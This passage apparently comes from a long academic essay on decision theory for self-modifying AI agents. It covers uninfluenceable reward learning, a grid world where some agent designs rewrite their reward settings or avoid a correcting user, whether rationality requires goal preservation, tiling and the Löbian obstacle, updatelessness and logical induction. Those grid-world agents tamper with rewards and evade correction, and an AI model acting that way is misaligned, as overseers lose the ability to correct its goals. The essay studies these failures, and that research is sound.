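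The goal has to be fixed independently of what the program does. Suppose the program is already certain that its owner would say "chess", but its values stay evenly divided until it hears him say so. Asking is then worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5, so the program doesn't ask. Armstrong's first remedy, a rule like van Fraassen's reflection principle, requires the program's expected later credence in each goal to equal its present credence, whatever it does. Under this rule, a program that knew its owner would say "chess" would already value chess.

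*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses another chess example to show that keeping the average fixed isn't enough. A coin toss decides which colour a program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the average is unchanged. But it should switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

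They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its goal only by learning facts about its environment. If R is a possible reward function, h the agent's history and μ a possible environment, this means that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about μ, but they have no effect on which goal goes with each μ.

In one experiment, an agent in a small grid could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move subtracted 0.1 from its score. The agent could learn which career was correct by asking a parent, and either parent would have said "doctor". One agent's goal was split evenly between the two careers until it asked. It never asked and went straight for the money, scoring 4.9 by its split goal but −0.1 by the correct one. A second agent, whose goal was whatever its mother would say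 if asked, collected the stethoscope at once and scored 0.9.

Such a learning process has to be worked out carefully in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify it while the agent is running, the agent will almost certainly be able to push it towards goals that are easier to achieve.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare several agent designs in one small grid world. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user in the grid will correct the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also reach the reward function's settings and change them.

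| Design | What the agent does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever rewards it will receive | Changes the settings so that both objects earn reward | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by its present reward function and foresees how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Judges by its present reward function and ignores how a change would affect its later actions | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings | Diamonds |
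| Tries to learn the reward function its designers intended | Goes to the user as soon as possible, if it knows the user is trustworthy | Diamonds |

The second design is Omohundro's goal-preserving agent, which fails here because it preserves its goal. The third design works because of the same ignorance that might lead the chess program to damage itself. Which of the two is better depends on whether accidents or mistaken goals are the greater danger.

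The fourth design seems the most promising, but it needs a rule for how the user's words and actions bear on the intended goal. The designers have to supply this rule, because the agent never observes the goal directly and so can't check the rule against experience. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent would also have the same reason to protect the rule as the chess program has to protect its prior. So an agent with a fixed but unknown goal may still learn badly, even though it has no wish to stop learning.

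### Agents that make mistakes

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. They found that the expected loss at step t can be as large as roughly

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

With γ at 0.9, a future can be worth at most 10. If ε is 0.1, or 1 per cent of that maximum, the loss could grow to about 1 by step 23 and to the full 10 by step 45.

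Discounting causes this growth. Judged from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an error of size ε is enough for the agent to accept a successor whose behavior becomes terrible much later. By the first self's discounted standard, the total loss is no more than ε. The result is therefore most worrying if the designers care about the distant future and added discounting only to make the calculations manageable. It is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate.

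Mistaken knowledge, by contrast, causes a loss that doesn't keep growing over time. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), however long it runs and whether or not it can modify itself. The loss from false beliefs also has a fixed limit. These agents judge possible successors by their own mistaken standards. That gives them no reason to install a worse one, so they don't get worse, but it also means they won't correct the mistake by rewriting themselves.

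Later work let agents modify the way they learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that fits curves to data and can switch to more complicated curves whenever this increases its utility on the evidence it has. Even if each change looks like an improvement, a learner with no limit on complexity may end up able to fit any data at all, and then a good fit is no evidence that it will predict new cases well. Wang and colleagues prove that, for data drawn independently from a fixed source, a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learnability if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of everything it might turn itself into. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

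This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because their learner accepts any change that increases its utility immediately. A realistic agent that foresaw the damage to its later learning would refuse the change. But to foresee that damage, the agent would need to predict how well its later self will learn from data that neither has seen.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to methods for making AI systems safe, such as training on human feedback. These methods work only if the system can still learn from them. If an agent's improvements to itself happen to make it less responsive to later training, people may no longer be able to correct its goal, even if the agent never tried to protect that goal.

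## A painter who lets her goal lapse, and whether keeping a goal is rationally required

The theorem about realistic agents leaves open whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require this.

One of the paper's examples is about a woman called Marian. In a critic's simplified version, she wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On Monday she paints the first half. But unless she also presses a button that day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this but doesn't press the button.

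The paper's argument, applied to her, runs as follows:

1. An agent is instrumentally irrational only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has.
2. On Monday, Marian has the goal and does that day's painting.
3. On Tuesday she doesn't paint, but she no longer has the goal.
4. So there is no time at which she neglects a required means to a goal she then has.

This conclusion is about what rationality permits. The paper accepts that an agent who preserves a goal is usually more likely to achieve it, and that preserving it is usually rational. It claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't by itself make an agent irrational, and it doesn't predict that any AI will abandon one.

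### Means and ends

The argument relies on a distinction between *means-rationality*, which is adopting suitable means to an end, and *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* shows how someone can have the first without the second. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows that he can do so only by pressing a certain button. If he intends to press it, his intentions are coherent. But if what he ought to do depends on what is valuable and not on what he desires, he presumably ought not to intend to press it.

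Marian may have had good reasons to want a blue wall, and these would also be reasons to go on wanting one. But defenders of the argument for goal preservation can't rely on such reasons. They usually combine the argument with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so they can't assume that an AI has a good reason for its goal. Gandhi would have refused to become someone who wanted to murder because he believed that murder was wrong, but an AI that wants to destroy buildings may not believe that leaving them standing is wrong. Changing its goal also may not make the AI worse off, as it might a person, because the AI may have no well-being.

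A common view of means-rationality seems to support the paper. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues for the "wide-scope" view that rationality requires a person either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives the example of a ruler who believes he will stay in power only if he intends to kill his rival. It doesn't follow that he ought to intend the killing, since he could instead give up the intention to stay in power. Likewise, Marian could give up the wall.

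But this helps only if she gives up the goal by the time she decides about the button. On Monday evening, Marian still intends the wall to be blue, believes it will be blue only if she presses the button, and doesn't intend to press it. The wide-scope requirement forbids this combination as incoherent, even though her goal will lapse overnight.

### The delay objection

Suppose Marian will still want a blue wall on Tuesday, but throws away her only brush on Monday. She is irrational on Monday, even though she won't fail to finish the wall until Tuesday. Letting the goal lapse seems to be the same kind of mistake, since on Tuesday she will need the goal as much as she will need the brush. The paper calls this the *delay objection*.

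Its answer is that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures that it will later lack the means it needs, but not if the missing means is the goal itself. Someone who loses a goal can't fail at it while she still has it, because the failure comes only after she has lost the goal.

The critic replies that being means-irrational is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, not failing to achieve it. If Marian pressed the button and painted all Tuesday, but a storm knocked the wall down, she would have failed without being irrational. So we should look at the moment when she decides about the button. She has the goal then, knows that keeping it is a necessary means to achieving it, and decides not to keep it.

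This reply seems right, but it depends on the word "necessary". If Marian could hire someone to finish the wall, as the midnight creature did with its mural, she would no longer need to keep the goal herself. An AI that could set up another system to finish its work would also have less reason to protect its own goal.

The paper's answer also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her sister to inherit her house but never gets round to signing a will. When the house goes to someone else, she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails at a goal while she has it. Yet she surely neglected a necessary means while she was alive. One could reply that the paper's exception covers only cases where the missing means is keeping the goal, and what she failed to do was sign a will. But the exception was justified because the failure comes when the agent no longer has the goal, and that is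 true of her too.

### Whether the goal is about the wall

One can also state the objection in terms of the goal instead of the agent. Marian wanted the wall to be blue, and on Tuesday it will be half blue, whatever she wants by then.

Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's cake. A reader of the paper counted how often she would fail to eat cake she was offered, and got zero if she kept the goal and one if she abandoned it. On the paper's view, she has no failures in either case, because the goal she falls short of on Tuesday is no longer hers.

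Which count is right depends on what Ronya wanted. Most people who look forward to cake want it only if they will still feel like it when it comes. If Ronya's goal was like that, she loses nothing by abandoning it. But if Marian's goal is about the wall, it has no such condition. The young nobleman likewise wanted the peasants to have his land even if he stopped caring about them.

One possible reply is that a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and that an AI's goals may not work like human desires. Another reader objected that a goal without the force of a desire isn't really a goal, just as you don't really have the goal of finishing a report if you tell your boss you mean to finish it but have no wish to. The objection applies to Marian too. Her goal was strong enough to make her paint all Monday, so the paper needs to explain why that goal has no bearing on whether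 she presses the button.

Readers of the paper also contrasted two kinds of agent. One judges the whole future by its present values, like the realistic chess program. The other judges each moment by the values it will have then, like the hedonistic chess program. Suppose Monday's Marian values the finished wall at 10 and pressing the button at -1. If the goal lapses, Tuesday's Marian will want only a long lunch, which she is sure to get and will value at 12. Monday's Marian doesn't care about the lunch.

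| | Press the button | Let the goal lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Value by Monday's values | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 |
| Value by each day's own values | 10 − 1 = 9 | 12 |
| Times she neglects a goal she then has, on the paper's view | 0 | 0 |

She should press the button by the first standard and let the goal lapse by the second. The paper argues, without relying on the second standard, that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, whether or not it satisfies anything. This corresponds to the tie in the last row.

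But the last row can't guide Marian's choice. If she tried above all to avoid neglecting her goals, she would do best to have none. The count can at most limit what she may rationally do, so she still needs something to aim at. On Monday, her only aim in the example is a blue wall. One of the readers added that researchers have so far failed to find a satisfying formula for an agent that is indifferent to changes in its goals. The indifferent design in the grid world relied on the agent's ignorance.

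Several readers suspected that the paper had a short-sighted agent in mind. Suppose a machine can choose between two actions that each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes its goal to making cakes. If the machine counts only the next ten paperclips, it will be indifferent. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, it will avoid the change, unless the new goal would lead it to act in the same way. The paper's defence is that its argument doesn't depend on how far ahead an agent looks, and that the real dispute is over what it means to have a goal.

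Southan, one of the paper's three authors, raises this question about two more characters. Ally is an altruist whose final goal is to treat everyone's interests exactly like her own, and Egon is an egoist who wants to satisfy only his own interests. Southan would want an explanation of why either of them should protect their goal, and doubts that any would be convincing.

The critic doesn't have to claim that final goals deserve protection for their own sake. Ally has a reason to remain an altruist because she cares about other people's interests, which will suffer if she stops being one. Egon's case depends on what he means by his interests. If he means his health and comfort, he should refuse to become an altruist who would sacrifice them. If he means getting whatever he wants at the time, he should be happy to exchange an expensive taste for a cheap one.

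### A reason that belongs to Monday's self

The paper examines Marian at each moment and finds nothing wrong. Its argument may therefore seem to follow from Hedden's view of time-slices, which many decision theorists share, according to Thoma (2024). If that view is right, no rule of rationality requires Tuesday's Marian to want what Monday's Marian wanted.

But Monday's Marian still has to choose well by her own standards, and she can press the button that day. She values pressing it at 9 and not pressing it at 0, so she should press it. This conclusion doesn't require a norm about how her attitudes on the two days should fit together. She can think of Tuesday's self as a colleague who will finish the wall only if someone gets her to care about it.

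Judging each time-slice alone also explains what the paper gets right. Tuesday's Marian isn't irrational if she leaves the wall half blue. Neither self would be irrational if the goal had vanished overnight without warning. If Marian had lost interest in the wall on Monday afternoon, she would have had no reason to press the button that evening. A self has this reason to preserve the goal only if she has the goal and can affect whether later selves will have it.

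Another possible reply draws on Sergio Tenenbaum's idea, discussed in Andreou (2023), that someone may be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment during it. Suppose Marian's button works every day, and each day's delay adds only a tiny risk that she will lose the goal before she presses it. It may be reasonable on any given day to wait until tomorrow, but if she always waits, she will eventually lose the goal. If Tenenbaum is right, we can't show that she is rational just by checking each moment separately. We don't need his idea in the original case, because she can press the button only on Monday and we can criticize her decision not to press it then.

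### From Marian to AI

Even if Marian should press the button, it doesn't follow that every advanced AI will protect its goal. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, which discusses work by the philosopher Totschnig, states a strong version of the argument for goal preservation, in which an entity that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never knowingly alter that function. "Never" is too strong, given Omohundro's exceptions. The argument also assumes the entity cares about nothing else, so it doesn't cover an AI that gives weight to its later selves' values, as Pettigrew recommends for people, or one whose goals are conditional, as Ronya's may have been.

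It is easier to defend the claim that rationality favours keeping a goal than the claim that it requires doing so. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly selected basic desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards preserving those desires. This supports Bostrom's view that goal preservation is useful for a wide range of goals, though a bias can have many exceptions.

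Such a bias is also far from enough to show that AI will be dangerous, since an AI might protect its goal and have no use for power over people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the leading defences of the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue similar means, and argues that none supports a version strong enough to show that AIs would disempower humanity by seeking power.

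Southan accepts that there may be other grounds for expecting AIs to keep their goals. One reader argued that developers will probably build AIs that judge the whole future by their present values, because people are roughly like this, today's AIs seem to be somewhat like this, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that aren't. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it applies only to AIs that resemble people or current systems, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion about any likely superintelligence, however alien. Developers might also find a way to lock in a goal, so that an AI would keep it whether or not it had any reason to.

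## An agent that learns by thinking, and which earlier judgment has authority

Marian's two selves disagreed because she lost a goal, but Emil changes his mind while keeping his goal and observing nothing new. On Monday, a friend offers him a bet that costs 6 euros and returns 10 if a certain distant digit of π is even. He thinks the digit is as likely to be even as odd, so he values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1 euro. That night he works out that the digit is even, so on Tuesday he values the same bet at 10 − 6 = 4 euros.

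This resembles the patient's blood test. Emil knows on Monday that the digit will turn out to be even or odd, and his best plan is to calculate first and buy the bet only if it is even, which is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2. But the proof that the patient would follow her best plan relied on probability theory, which doesn't allow Emil's credence of 0.5. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016). If A implies B, probability theory requires at least as much credence in B as in A. If the digit is even, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and Emil should have been as sure of it on Monday as he was that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to anything else he could work out by calculating, so a perfect Bayesian never learns anything by thinking.

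Other thoughts are harder to plan for. Emil might think of an objection to something he has always believed, or of a new possibility. The patient's selves agreed on a plan partly because she could foresee what she might learn. If Monday's self has no plan for a new thought, Tuesday's self can't be rejecting Monday's plan. But an updateless agent is supposed to act on an earlier judgment, and an agent that learns by thinking has made many, some of them poor.

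### Trust between an agent's moments

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would choose not to modify its later selves. It calls time-slices "agent-moments". One agent-moment *trusts* another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications. A property of an agent *tiles*, like a pattern repeating across a floor, if earlier moments trust later ones when the possible modifications include removing that property. Tiling is a form of reflective stability, described as a relation between time-slices.

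Most earlier work on tiling concerned agents that rely on proof. Suppose a machine does only what it can prove to be safe, and is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. To get this, it would have to prove that its own axioms only ever prove true things. *Löb's theorem* prevents this. If □A means "A is provable from these axioms", the theorem states that

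if the axioms prove □A → A, then they prove A.

If the machine could prove the principle for every claim, it could prove it for "1 + 1 = 3", and could then prove that 1 + 1 = 3. So a consistent machine can't approve a successor as careful as itself, at least by this route. It may be able to approve one with weaker axioms, but that successor would need a still weaker successor of its own. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the *Löbian obstacle*. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that can prove itself safe only after a small change to its rule.

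Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't prove that such agents would trust themselves. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* later outlined some conditions under which they might. By the time of *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski had lost interest in the proof-based approach. Demski thinks that agents are better described as maximizing expected value, and that it is better to prove that a whole system has some safety property than to make it prove that each of its acts is safe.

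### Choosing a whole plan at once

The simplest theorem in *Understanding Trust* is about an updateless agent that uses its prior to choose a complete plan. Suppose a robot plays Iris's game with the stranger. On Monday it can rewire itself so that it will have to pay after heads. Or it can move the soldering iron as if rewiring itself, change nothing, and pay after heads anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is *fair*, meaning that a plan's expected value depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. Both plans are then worth $45.

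The same argument works for any plan that includes rewiring. Some other plan leads to the same behaviour without it, and by fairness that plan is worth just as much. So the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself. It might still do so when the two plans tie, since it would lose nothing by its own standards. Designers who want a safeguard to last may not be satisfied with a robot that is indifferent to removing it.

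The fairness assumption rules out, for example, a stranger who rewards only robots with fresh solder on their circuits. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise an agent could do worse just for not modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything, leaving the later selves no decisions to make. Real agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises. Demski and colleagues therefore adopt what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle*. Under this principle, a theorem about trust must allow for an earlier self who can't predict what the later self will do and must rely on more general knowledge of how the later self makes decisions.

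### Choosing one act at a time

Wei Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, from 2009, fits this principle better. The agent considers each situation separately. When it observes o, it takes the act a that has the highest value of

E(u | I do a when I observe o),

where E is the expected value according to its prior, not its updated credences.

Dai soon noticed that the selves of such an agent can fail to coordinate. Suppose an agent presses either a red or a green button, forgets doing so, is told that this is its second turn, and presses again. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. If q is its credence that its other self presses red, pressing red is worth 5q and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above 2/3. Both selves may do this and end up with $5, so the first self would want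 to rewire the second to press green.

One way to restore trust is to assume that if a whole plan is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each act in it also looks at least as good when considered separately. The agent then has no reason to modify itself. But Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

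Their third theorem replaces this with five more specific assumptions:

- Each act of self-modification fixes only one response, in a different situation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire, on the supposition that the later self was going to respond that way anyway.
- The agent expects at least as much from a later self that picks its part of the best pair of acts, whatever that is, as from any particular pair it could name.
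- The agent is certain that the response that looks best to its later self on its own is also part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that its later self will follow the same decision rule, though it may not know which act the rule will select.

Suppose the agent considers forcing its later self to give a particular response. Under the second assumption, forcing the response is worth no more than knowing that the later self would give it anyway. Under the third, that knowledge is worth no more than knowing that the later self will do its part in the best pair. The fourth and fifth assumptions imply that the agent already expects its later self to do its part. So the agent gains nothing by rewiring itself, and it can conclude this without knowing what its later self will do.

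Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe" and expect that later work can relax them but not remove them entirely. An agent that learns from experience could never finish learning whether a permanent change to itself was good, because most of the consequences would always be still to come. The theorem also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, and the framework they cite for doing this consistently would take more computation than any real machine could perform.

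The third assumption, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax", is especially strong. Suppose a chess program estimates that it has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it makes a certain queen sacrifice, but only a 60 per cent chance if it plays whatever move its search recommends. It would then prefer to commit to the sacrifice now. The assumption rules this out by requiring the program to value the unknown move at least as highly as any move it could name. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A strong player may have a rough idea, but the theorem requires an estimate that is never too low.

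### When an updateless agent should use what it has learned

An agent that acts on its prior may seem bound to waste whatever it has learned since. Demski and colleagues use a variant of the stranger's game to show that this isn't so. The stranger now uses a biased coin, and Iris starts out thinking that every possible bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, he lets her see some practice flips. If h is her credence in heads after seeing them, the plan to pay is worth

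−10h + 100(1 − h),

which is positive when h is below 10/11.

With her prior, her credence that the next flip will be heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2) after she sees k heads in n flips. If she sees ten heads in ten flips, h is 11/12, and paying is worth about −0.83. She should refuse, provided the stranger bases his prediction on what she would do after the flips she actually saw.

But he might ignore the practice flips. If the coin lands tails, he would then give her the $100 with a probability equal to her average chance of paying across all the practice results she might have seen. Her willingness to pay after ten heads would therefore also earn her money in cases where the practice flips came out differently. The table shows how much this willingness adds to the value of her plan, judged before any flips.

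| | Expected cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger takes account of the practice flips | 10 × 1/12 = 0.83 | 100 × 1/132 = 0.76 |
| The stranger ignores them | 10 × 1/12 = 0.83 | 100 × 1/2 × 1/11 = 4.55 |

So if he ignores the flips, she should ignore them too and pay whatever they were.

An updateless agent acts as if it had updated whenever its choice in one situation doesn't affect the value or probability of the others. The patient was in this position, because her choice after a positive result made no difference to what would happen after a negative one. Demski and colleagues want a limited reasoner to treat the results of its thinking the same way, using them unless it has a good reason not to.

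### Why the earliest self is a poor authority

Suppose the stranger uses Emil's digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, he asks for $10. If it is odd, he pays $100, provided he predicts that the player would have paid if it had been even. Whether it is best to plan to pay depends on which of the player's past selves we ask:

| The player's state | Credence that the digit is even | Value of planning to pay |
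|---|---|---|
| Has barely begun to think | 0.95, by accident | −9.5 + 5 = −4.5 |
| Has noticed that about half the digits are even | 0.5 | −5 + 50 = 45 |
| Has worked out that this one is even | 1 | −10 |

The self in the first row would refuse because of an unfounded credence. The self in the last row knows that the $100 was never possible, since the digit could not have been odd. The middle self seems the most sensible to consult, but an agent that acts on its earliest judgment would follow the first. This problem doesn't arise with an ordinary coin, because we can suppose that Iris started with a reasonable prior. Demski and colleagues describe the "prior" of a limited reasoner as "terrible", because the reasoner hasn't yet had time to make its beliefs fit together.

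*Logical induction* is a theory of how such beliefs should improve. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as market prices. A share in a mathematical claim is worth a dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. Day by day, a slow process proves more theorems. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Polynomial time means that the calculation time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

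A bookmaker who has done more arithmetic than Emil can take his money without showing that Emil is irrational. Logical induction therefore requires only that a reasoner not be *easy* to exploit, which is weaker than requiring it to avoid every Dutch book.

Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this standard. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give a credence of about 0.1 to any one of them being a 7, long before it can calculate them. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, much as van Fraassen's reflection principle requires. Logical induction therefore gives later selves authority over belief, whereas updateless choice gives an earlier self authority over action. An agent could follow both, but it would still need to decide which stage of its thinking should supply the credences for its plan.

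Logical induction doesn't settle which earlier judgment has authority, because its guarantees apply only in the long run and its first credences can be almost anything. The algorithm is also too inefficient to use in practice, and it doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

Another difficulty is that a plan needs a list of things the agent might learn, and it isn't clear what an agent observes when it only thinks. Demski and colleagues suggest using its complete list of credences at the time. But a sentence that described the whole list would be longer than any sentence on it, so the agent would have no credence about which list it will have tomorrow. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for these long sentences. If Q is a list of credences the agent might have tomorrow, its credence today in any claim A on its present list should be

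P(A) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(A),

where the sum is over all the possible lists. The patient's estimate of +1 was an average of her possible later estimates in the same way. Under Eisenstat's rules, an agent that changes its mind by thinking is updating in the ordinary way on the news that its list is now Q. But it could also satisfy the equation by being certain that none of its credences will change. Any new conclusion would then be something it had thought impossible, so the rules need strengthening.

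### Possibilities the earlier self never considered

Emil at least knew on Monday that the digit would be either even or odd. Suppose the patient, who had planned to accept treatment after a positive result, gets that result on Tuesday and then thinks of a third possibility, a rare disease that also makes the test positive and that the treatment makes worse. Her plan literally covers this case, but she made it assuming that anyone with a positive result was either healthy or had the illness she already knew about.

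The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013, now known as *reverse Bayesianism*. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the old ones may lose some credence to it, but they should keep their proportions:

P₁(A) / P₁(B) = P₀(A) / P₀(B)

for any A and B that the agent could already describe. After the positive result, the patient's credences were 0.75 that she had the illness and 0.25 that she was healthy. If she now gives 0.2 to the rare disease, they become 0.6 and 0.2. If the treatment is worth −40 to someone with the rare disease, its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −3, and she should refuse it. The rule gives her earlier self authority over how the old possibilities compare with each other. It doesn't determine how much credence to give the new one.

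The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that the old proportions must always stay the same. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you suspect an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had already considered both an affair and mere friendship, but the new suggestion could innocently explain what you saw, so it should make an affair seem less likely relative to friendship. If this is right, becoming aware of a new possibility can change what the old evidence supports, and even the earlier self's comparisons may lose their authority.

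*Open-minded updatelessness* is an attempt to allow for this in a theory of action. One of the people who proposed it explained, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay about updateless decision theory, that an agent may revise its prior by becoming aware of new possibilities or by reflecting on the principles for choosing a prior. The patient could then follow the plan she would have made on Monday if she had thought of the rare disease. This seems right. But, like the wife in Parfit's story, she has to judge what an earlier self would have accepted, and she may find it easy to believe that her earlier self would have agreed.

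In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) argues for updateless choice but considers the need for a prior a real drawback. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's present state of mind to make a recommendation, while an updateless theory also requires an account of what a real agent's prior is and which mathematical truths it includes. Demski suggests that an agent might carry a prior along with its current credences, so that the prior could change when the agent starts to think in new concepts.

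### What remains unproved

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports a limited theorem about trust for agents that decide using logical induction. Demski and colleagues don't yet have one for an updateless agent that learns by thinking, but they conjecture that adding two rules to Eisenstat's would help them get one. The first requires the agent's expectation for the sum of two quantities to equal the sum of its expectations for each, even when the sentences involved are very long. The second, which Soto suggested, requires an agent that believes a universal claim to believe each instance of it to the same degree, including instances too long for it to have considered. They expect even a successful theorem to be "woefully unrealistic".

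Some people doubt that such a theorem is possible. Another reader of the essay on open-minded updatelessness thought that updateless agents are probably not reflectively stable. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* don't rule this out, because they apply only to agents that meet their assumptions.

A follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes some of those assumptions. Demski calls it an incremental improvement in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026). The earlier theorems treated self-modification as a special kind of act that always works as intended. In the new paper, the agent thinks any act has some chance of disrupting its own computation, as a person might worry about drinking or going without sleep. The paper grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that different instances of an updateless agent might communicate, according to Demski's writing notes (2025).

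*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned paper on a personal website, replaces the assumption about the unknown best move with a weaker one. The agent may misjudge how well its later self will choose, as long as the error shrinks to zero on average as it learns. Each self-modification can still fix only one response. To guarantee the best result without further assumptions about how the values of its acts are related, the agent must also commit to trying every combination of acts repeatedly, though less and less often. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent might stop exploring this way, so an agent that relies on this guarantee would need some reason to keep its commitment.

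Demski's next project sets updateless choice aside. It models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.
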